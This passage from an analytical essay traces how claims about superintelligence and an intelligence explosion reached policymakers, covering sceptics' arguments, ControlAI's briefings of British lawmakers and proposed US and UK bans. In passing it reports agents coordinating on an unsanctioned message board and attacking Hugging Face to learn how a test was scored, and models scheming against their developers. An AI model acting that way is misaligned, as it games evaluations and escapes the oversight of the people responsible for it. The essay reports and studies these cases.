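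El Louadi's second premise was that progress had been smooth, with no sign of acceleration. His main graph cannot show this, because he calculated its line from the growth in computing power, using a formula that predicts performance from computing power alone and does not account for AI improving itself. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities had begun rising faster in April 2024, though perhaps for reasons unrelated to AI improving AI. El Louadi's other graph compares rising research spending with shrinking gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. By 2025 the best models answered about nine in ten of its questions correctly, so large gains were no longer possible.

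El Louadi also saw no evidence that models could act strategically on their own. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 has since provided some. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. That is far from wanting to destroy humanity, but the agents' behavior does not fit El Louadi's description of current models as "narrow" artefacts.

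El Louadi cites no source for his claim that standard techniques had cut catastrophic failure rates by orders of magnitude year after year. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (October 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low as of July. But it gave the models' limited capabilities as the main reason, ahead of safeguards or alignment training, and those limits may not last.

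His warning of a financial bubble has held up better. 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026) that chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November 2026. That drop doesn't prove that the technology is failing, since investors can overpay for one that works.

The division between observable and speculative risks is useful, but El Louadi applies it unevenly. His leading example of an observable harm is that more than 300 million jobs are "at risk", which is a forecast. He also leaves out qualifications in the works he criticises. He says that *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book both assert that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. But *AI 2027* has an ending in which people survive, and the book's claim depends on someone building a superintelligence.

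### Transformative AI without the explosion

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a sceptical position that does not depend on AI's weaknesses, so they need not revise it each time AI improves. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they do not assume that this process ends in superintelligence. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do.

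Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This fits METR's finding that models which did well on long software tasks failed to design a useful evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reforming institutions and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

Their position gives ethicists and people who fear catastrophe something to work on together, because a hospital or court that can cope with faulty AI today is better prepared for more capable AI later. It is weakest on harms that don't depend on institutions adopting AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not have to wait the ten years that a hospital may take to reorganise itself around AI. An intelligence explosion inside one company's laboratory would likewise depend much more on that company's computers and staff than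 on habits elsewhere.

### Attempts to bring the groups together

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, argue that dividing the debate into two opposing camps is a caricature. People disagree about many separate questions, such as whether intelligence can be measured, whether companies profit from talk of extinction and whether developers should release powerful models openly, and someone's answer to one need not predict their answers to the rest. Both supposed camps want strong regulation, distrust technology companies' promises and support many of the same policies.

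The terms used in the dispute can mislead. Calling bias "short-term" suggests that it will soon disappear, and reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a person wrongly arrested because of an algorithm was never unsafe. Bristow and colleagues think the main real disagreement is about how likely AI is to escape human control, and that disputes about money and urgency largely follow from it. They also observe that the two communities grew out of different disciplines and have often had little real contact. Counts of joint papers and citations between them would show how wide the gap is and whether it is closing.

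More contact might change some opinions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts least familiar with safety concepts were also the least worried about catastrophe. Ignorance may have made them complacent, but it is equally possible that they didn't read about the subject because they weren't worried. The survey also didn't ask people who fear superintelligence how much they knew about research on bias.

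*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) connects present harms to existential risk. A "risk factor" makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to handle, but does not destroy humanity by itself. For example, AI that spreads false information could weaken the response to a pandemic, and a race between states for better AI could make war more likely. Large companies can also become hard for governments to control. When Australia proposed in 2021 that platforms should pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine.

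None of this requires superintelligence, so people who reject the singularity can accept it. But an ethicist may dislike the suggestion that a false arrest, already an injustice, deserves attention because it might contribute to a catastrophe. The approach also leaves out self-improving machines, so an audience would still need an explanation of the long-term claim.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose a definition that AI ethicists and safety researchers could share, under which AI safety includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, from biased hiring software to machines that escape control. They point out that many safety researchers accept this definition in principle but treat bias and privacy as marginal in practice. Under the shared definition, funders would compare projects by how much harm each could prevent, and governments that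 wanted advice on AI safety would have to hear from both groups. The two groups would still disagree about which projects to fund, because they disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are.

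## How the claims reached policymakers

The first expert bodies to assess the singularity for outsiders concluded that nobody needed to act on it yet. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of leading researchers to study the long-term future of AI. AAAI asked the panel to examine the "myths and potential realities" of public anxieties, and to consider whether policies should restrict what autonomous systems do. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, California, where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975.

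Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, report that the panel's members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The panel had at least considered the right claim, since Horvitz and Selman describe the explosion as computers designing computers more intelligent than themselves. But their interim report gives hardly any reasons for rejecting it. The closest they come is to contrast AI's steady progress, which researchers themselves found somewhat disappointing, with the power to modify genes that the biologists of 1975 had suddenly gained. Steady progress is a reason to expect no explosion soon, but not to think one unlikely in the long run.

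The panel suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were improbable and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Some members also wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" better, which makes the reassurance seem somewhat premature. The panel's short-term warnings have held up better. One group worried that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that could learn about its victims and act in secret, and recommended working on defences in advance.

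About five years later, Selman wrote in the slides *Intelligence Explosion* that many AI researchers now thought progress was accelerating dramatically. The main reason was that machines had begun to see and hear, so engineers could connect older methods of planning and reasoning to the real world. Much of this ability came from neural networks, which many researchers had given up on. The panel had been unworried largely because of the pace of progress, and its members had not foreseen how soon that pace would change.

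Selman still found no agreement about what to do. The biologists could contain dangerous experiments in secure laboratories, but a technique such as face recognition is much harder to restrict because it has many harmless uses. The panel led mainly to more study. In *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) names the panel as the origin of that long-running project.

### The White House in 2016

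In October 2016 a committee of the Obama administration published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The committee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", a passage that MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces. It described how AI systems might build more intelligent successors, and acknowledged that people might lose control of them or even die out. It contrasted this "dystopian vision" with the view of many researchers, who expected safe systems that would work as helpers and teammates.

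The committee gave two main reasons for its conclusion. According to Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016), it thought machines that learn and respond as people do were still decades away. It also thought the government should adopt almost the same policies in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified.

The second reason is better because it doesn't depend on a forecast. For example, research on making AI systems safe is worth funding whether or not the forecast is right. But the argument fails for measures whose only purpose is to prevent superintelligence, and it gives a government no way to notice when the two sets of policies begin to diverge.

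Barack Obama also gave a political reason. In an interview with *Wired*, quoted in World Economic Forum (2016), he said that most people were worrying about losing their jobs to machines, not about the singularity. He was probably right about most people, and polls ten years later still show AI extinction low among voters' priorities. These priorities indicate what voters want a government to discuss, but they don't measure how large the risk is.

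*White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* argues that the committee made a more basic mistake by underestimating AI, which led it to make weak recommendations about transparency. Its author, who also wrote the 2002 book *Super-Intelligent Machines*, feared that the most intelligent minds would one day discuss policy in languages that ordinary people could not understand, and wanted the public to have democratic control over AI well before then.

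### From the Luddite Award to the Senate

Some organisations in Washington went further than the committee and campaigned against the warnings. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to a group of scientists and celebrities who had warned that AI could doom humanity. ITIF (2016) named Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking and accused the group of stirring up "fear and hysteria". It argued that their alarm distracted people from AI's enormous benefits and could discourage investment.

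This is another argument that the warnings distract people, here from AI's benefits rather than its present harms. *Nature*'s editors later claimed that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investors rather than deters them. Investment in AI has risen sharply since 2016, so the warnings evidently did not frighten investors away.

The name of the award also caused offence. The ACM Ubiquity blog post *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* replied that not all innovation is good. It also mentioned the previous year's main winners, the American states that had stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers. Musk runs Tesla, so ITIF had called his company's opponents Luddites and then, within a year, applied the same label to him.

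By 2023 the sceptics had become more careful. Carnegie Endowment (2023) told policymakers that AI would be disruptive with or without superintelligence, but that it continued a decades-long growth in the role of data and mathematics. Its main evidence was that people were still central to AI's most impressive achievements. For example, supposed discoveries by AI depended on scientists who had restated old problems in a form that AI could handle. That example is now out of date, because AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics with far less human help.

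On 6 December 2023 the Senate held a forum on "doomsday scenarios", one of a series for senators considering AI legislation. In a written statement for ITIF, Omaar (2023) objected to the phrase "God-like AI", which the investor Ian Hogarth had used in the *Financial Times*. Omaar argued that such religious language evokes a story about arrogant scientists instead of conveying facts. Physicists had faced the same problem with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. A popular book had called one particle the "God particle", and newspapers wrote about black holes that might swallow the Earth, which did not happen.

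Omaar is right about the language, but the comparison with the collider is weak. Physicists had a strong reason to consider the collider safe, because cosmic rays have been causing more energetic collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years without harm. There is no similar safety record for superintelligence. Hogarth's definition also usefully mentions a computer that "learns and develops autonomously", which Omaar doesn't discuss. This phrase at least hints at a machine that improves without human help.

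In the statement, Omaar acknowledged that experts disagree about the risk and that lawmakers, who cannot know which experts are right, will have to deal with the possibility. Unlike the Luddite Award, the statement did not urge lawmakers to dismiss the risk. Omaar proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, to agree on a definition of AGI, develop tests for it and plan what to do if someone built it.

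A shared definition would help, but a government can ask AI companies what they are building, unlike astronomers, who have to wait for a signal. If AI systems were speeding up their own development, a test for finished AGI might also warn governments too late. Ord's later proposal that companies report how long each generation of AI takes to develop would probably give more warning.

### Baum on scepticism as a political tool

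Organised scepticism has a long history in other industries. In 2018 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, wrote two papers on whether it might also arise over superintelligence. One is about "politicised" scepticism, doubt that people express in public for some purpose other than understanding the subject better. Tobacco companies used it from the 1950s onwards. They needed only to persuade officials and the public that the science was unsettled, not to prove that cigarettes were safe.

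Baum found little politicised scepticism in the debate about superintelligence, but some signs of it. Academics had a motive to play down bold predictions, because broken promises had cost the field its funding in the past. Technology executives had a motive to avoid regulation. Baum expected politicised scepticism to be unusually effective if it came, because many of the best-informed experts work for the companies that would build the technology, some of those companies control what people read online, and nobody can settle the question by experiment before a superintelligence exists.

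Baum also considered the opposite strategy, in which companies express concern to look responsible and so avoid regulation. Since then, the heads of leading AI companies have signed a statement about extinction, and the industry has also raised money to influence elections. García Martínez (2026) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that technology companies and investors were mobilising up to $200 million against American politicians they considered unsupportive of AI. This puts pressure on politicians without necessarily spreading doubt about the risk, so it is not quite the tobacco strategy.

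The Luddite Award looks politicised by Baum's definition, since ITIF openly wanted to protect investment. The same definition covers a campaigner who warns about AI to get a law passed, because the campaigner is also speaking for a purpose other than better understanding. In both cases, the motive is a reason to check the argument but not to reject it.

The other paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (Baum, 2018), addresses false claims, whatever their motive. Baum's clearest example is from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that as far as he knew nobody was trying to build AGI. A survey had found 45 such projects, including one at Pinker's university.

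Baum recommends preventing misinformation where possible, because it is hard to remove. In one kind of experiment, people read that volatile chemicals had caused a fire, then learned that there were none. They accepted the correction but still blamed the chemicals when they retold the story. Baum suggests teaching prominent people about the subject before they comment on it, and damaging the reputations of those who keep repeating false claims. He cites an experiment in which American state legislators made fewer false statements after receiving letters about how fact-checkers could harm them.

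This works for Pinker's claim but could be harmful where the facts are uncertain. Baum also counts as misinformation any claim that later turns out to be false, so at least one side in every open dispute is spreading misinformation. He recommends building and publicising an expert consensus, as climate scientists have done. In 2009 the closest thing to a consensus was the AAAI panel's view that radical outcomes were improbable. If people had punished dissent from that view, they would have discouraged the warnings that many researchers took seriously five years later.

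### A briefing in Westminster

The best records of how someone explains superintelligence to lawmakers come from ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with the British parliament, published one account after about 70 briefings and another after 140. She wrote both as advice for other campaigners and has an interest in the campaign's success, but she includes many of the awkward moments.

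ControlAI started with no contacts in parliament. García Martínez (2025) writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that it first looked for politicians interested in AI, which was slow, and then emailed everyone. ControlAI kept writing to those who did not reply, and some were grateful for the reminders. At the end of each meeting, García Martínez asked for the name of a colleague who might be interested. Of the 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026, 126 were with politicians and 14 were with their staff only. About 42% of those briefed sat in the House of Commons, 35% in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

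Briefings lasted about 45 minutes. Between 80% and 85% of the politicians in the first group knew AI mainly from occasional use of a chatbot, and many welcomed the chance to ask "silly questions". García Martínez began by giving the politician the 2023 extinction statement and its list of signatories. Some were surprised to find Bill Gates or the heads of AI companies on the list, and García Martínez could then ask what had made these people so worried. García Martínez chose this over opening with the claim that AI could cause extinction, because the listener would immediately ask how, and a young organisation's policy adviser has little authority on the subject.

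The explanation that followed used two phrases that a politician could repeat to colleagues. The first was that AI is "grown, not built", because engineers write ordinary software line by line, but an AI system learns from data and nobody fully understands the result. The second was that companies are building agents as well as tools. García Martínez illustrated the danger with an experiment in which AI models schemed against their developers, and told listeners that nobody had programmed them to. The explanation then compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which companies have to prove safe before the public uses them. Newspaper articles and a YouGov poll, in which 87% of Britons wanted the same rule for AI, showed that voters might care.

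| Objection from politicians and staff | ControlAI's reply |
|---|---|
| Executives exaggerate the danger to attract investors | Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio agree with them, and some employees risked millions of dollars in shares to speak out |
| A company's board would stop a dangerous project | Do boards always prevent harm? |
| ChatGPT is "only good for chicken recipes" | Everyday use does not show what AI can do, so here are some worrying examples |
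| Governments cannot even remove harmful videos from the internet | That is why they should act before the technology is out |
| A machine would have to be conscious or evil to scheme | It only has to work out that its developer's plan does not serve its own goal |

The replies are reasonable, though the first one shows only that the warnings are sincere, not that they are correct. None of the objections is about whether AI can keep improving itself, but politicians had little reason to raise that, because neither account lists the self-improvement loop among the talking points. The briefing explains fairly well why a powerful AI system might be hard to control, but not why anyone expects AI to become so powerful. García Martínez concedes that few listeners grasped the scale of what might be coming.

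Finally, the politician had to decide whether to sign a public statement. Politicians could also introduce ControlAI to colleagues or host an event in parliament. After one politician interrupted the explanation to ask what to do about the problem, García Martínez began mentioning possible actions much earlier.

### What a signature shows

When ControlAI first showed its statement to politicians and their staff, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. About one in three of the first group did. Andrea (2026), also of ControlAI, later put the rate at about one in two. By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories from several parties. This is surprising because extinction came last in message tests on the public. But the politicians had much more time to listen, and they saw the names of famous experts without the 5% estimate that may have reassured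 people in AI Impacts' poll.

The statement says that leading scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, and that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Its signatories ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. They do not have to believe that extinction is likely, only that experts have warned about it. The statement does not define superintelligence, explain how it would cause harm or estimate how likely that is. It also does not call for a ban, so ControlAI cannot assume that every signatory supports its main aim.

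lgonza (2026) and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others in Britain. They belong to a group that works with ControlAI, took much of their data from it, let it comment on a draft and recommend giving it more money, so this is an outside evaluation only in a limited sense. They do disclose all this. They conclude that ControlAI recruited politicians about as fast as any campaign they examined, with only about three people working on it and on a subject new to parliament.

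They report that 48.5% of the politicians briefed signed afterwards, excluding anyone who had signed by email or before the meeting began. If the campaign's 160 or so meetings each involved one new politician, about 78 people would have signed after a briefing. The other 47 or so, more than a third of the total, would have signed without hearing the explanation first.

The success rate also seems to have risen sharply. If about 23 of the first 70 signed, about 55 of the next 90 must have signed, or about 60%. Perhaps the explanation improved, or some of the first group signed later. But García Martínez also reports that the campaign began to spread by itself once it had 40 to 50 supporters, because politicians found it easier to join colleagues they trusted. Later politicians may therefore have signed more because of that trust than because of the arguments.

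Whether ControlAI gathered support quickly depends on which campaign it is compared with. lgonza and the co-author count 125 signatures in 16 months, against 246 in five and a half years for Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, though García Martínez dates ControlAI's first briefings three months earlier than they do. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on the European Union, won the support of 87 members of the House of Commons in a year. ControlAI had about 46 after 16 months, so the People's Pledge recruited them about two and a half times as fast, but it had wealthy backers and a subject that was already familiar.

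The number of supporters is also a poor guide to whether legislation will pass. Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law collected 412 signatures on a parliamentary motion, which politicians can sign with little effort or risk, yet the law passed within three and a half years. By contrast, the Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 members of parliament to 49 after one election.

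Politicians' public actions are better evidence of conviction than their signatures. In December 2025 some members of the Commons called for a ban on superintelligence, and in January 2026 the House of Lords debated the subject twice, once on an international moratorium. Members repeatedly asked ministers about the government's plans. ControlAI also says its work led to a series of hearings in the Canadian parliament. All the witnesses Andrea lists warn about superintelligence, and two are from ControlAI. Unless the list omits sceptics who testified, the Canadian politicians will have heard the case without the strongest objections to it.

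It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway. Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible for technology, had already warned in early 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". García Martínez acknowledges that sexualised deepfakes and the speed of AI development also made politicians more receptive. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers had at least 530 recorded meetings on AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI.

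### Meetings with congressional staff

Earlier meetings in Washington went differently. In May and June 2023, a Center for AI Safety researcher who writes as Orpheus met American congressional staff 50 to 70 times. Orpheus and hath discuss the meetings in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. As in London, a short email to strangers was enough to get most of the meetings, and people were grateful for someone who would answer basic questions. Orpheus had expected ridicule but met hardly any. Some staff were already worried about something like Skynet, the computer system in *The Terminator*.

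Very few of the staff Orpheus met did anything about the problem, though many were glad that someone else was working on it. About one office in ten was considering legislation, and Orpheus counted around four staff members who both cared a great deal about extinction and could help a bill along. That is 6–8% of the meetings, far below ControlAI's rate for getting a statement signed, but helping with a bill takes much more effort than signing a statement. Orpheus also spoke mostly to junior and mid-level staff, who cannot commit a member of Congress to anything, and it had no simple request for them.

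The staff wanted a draft bill. Orpheus had ideas for a licensing system but no legal text, and later thought that bringing a draft bill would have made people take the meetings more seriously. The Center for AI Policy, another group, was writing a model bill while holding more than 50 such meetings, according to *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*.

Orpheus also played down the most unusual part of the argument, mentioning superintelligence, loss of control and self-improvement only in a longer list of dangers. Looking back, it would have emphasised them more. Both campaigns therefore left out most of the explanation of how an intelligence explosion would work, though ControlAI talked openly about extinction and losing control.

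### What members of Congress said in April 2026

On 16 April 2026, a subcommittee of the House of Representatives held a roundtable on AI with executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports remarks by eight members. One worried that federal employees were giving sensitive data to chatbots, another worried about pornographic images of real people, and a third worried that a model with moral objections might refuse to let soldiers fire. Others raised energy use or asked how to attract AI companies to their districts. Many were uneasy about the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into banks and government agencies.

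Only Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked whether the AI race meant "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of ITIF, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but added that the government should seriously fund AI safety research because people needed to know much more about how the models work. Ten years earlier, he had announced the Luddite Award. His new position resembles the White House committee's argument that safety research is worthwhile whether or not the worst fears are justified.

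The fear of extinction had reached Congress by then, but the reasons for it are harder to find in the reported remarks, none of which mentions AI improving AI. A news article can include only part of a discussion, and the members may have known more than they had time to say. Some people in government had read longer accounts. Vice-President Vance, for example, had read *AI 2027*.

### Superintelligence in legal language

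Laws have to be more precise than speeches, so they are a good test of how much of the argument lawmakers took up. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, proposed an amendment to a British cybersecurity bill. He had drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help, and eleven members from three parties sponsored it. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as a likely large-scale failure of vital infrastructure or severe harm to human life. It would also require a report on what might cause such emergencies, including the development of superintelligent AI.

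The amendment, which Andrea quotes, defines superintelligent AI systems by their ability to compromise national security autonomously, escape human oversight and "upend international stability". This definition describes what the systems might do to the world, but not how intelligent they are. A computer worm that spreads by itself and disables a country's power stations might therefore qualify, while a machine that far exceeded the best humans in every kind of thinking would not if its developers could keep it under control.

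The definition therefore makes danger part of what "superintelligence" means, so anyone who accepts it can no longer ask whether superintelligence would be dangerous, which is one of the main questions in dispute. This may do little harm in practice, because the power to shut systems down depends on an emergency and not on the definition. It could matter more if other legislators copied the wording into a ban.

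In September 2026 Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the bill from the Data for Progress poll, in the US Congress. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and also any system with certain "precursor" traits. The British wording is based on the damage a system does, while this bill is based on the system's traits, so that it can be stopped before it does any damage. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of superintelligence. But the list of traits has to be broad enough to stop a dangerous system early and narrow enough to leave existing products alone. At least one critic thinks it is too broad, judging by the headline of an article in the magazine *Reason* that November, which begins "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI".

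Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, which would outlaw the mechanism Good described. AI already does a growing share of AI research, so a literal ban would make current practice illegal. A workable ban would have to specify how much human involvement is enough. Whether an explosion occurs depends on the exponent in the growth equation, but legislators can hardly write that into a statute when nobody knows its value.

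Three other American proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, and the newsletter *Transformer* compared them in "The strongest AI bills yet". All would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which makes sense whether one fears superintelligence or faulty medical advice. It would do less about an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory, because the dangerous system might never be released. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to addressing the argument about acceleration, because it would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

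| Proposal | What it singles out | What officials would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| British amendment | Systems able to endanger national security and escape oversight | Whether a system could do such damage |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and its "precursor" traits | Whether existing systems already have those traits |
| Casar's narrower ban | AI that builds better AI | How much AI involvement in research is too much |
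| SAFE AI Act | The speed at which capabilities grow | Which measure of capability to use |

The British amendment covers the upheaval predicted in the singularity claim, the Sanders–Casar bill covers machines superior to humans, Casar's later proposal covers the self-improvement loop, and the SAFE AI Act covers the acceleration. A law need not state how likely the claim is to be true or give the best objection to it, but legislators need this information to judge whether a ban's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. The report that the British amendment calls for would be a natural place to include it.

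The last row of the table raises again the dispute over METR's time horizons and OpenAI's perplexity, since officials cannot limit growth without a unit to measure it in. Timing is another problem, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after Congress passed it. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double five times by then, and AI models would be completing tasks 32 times as long as those they could complete when the law passed.
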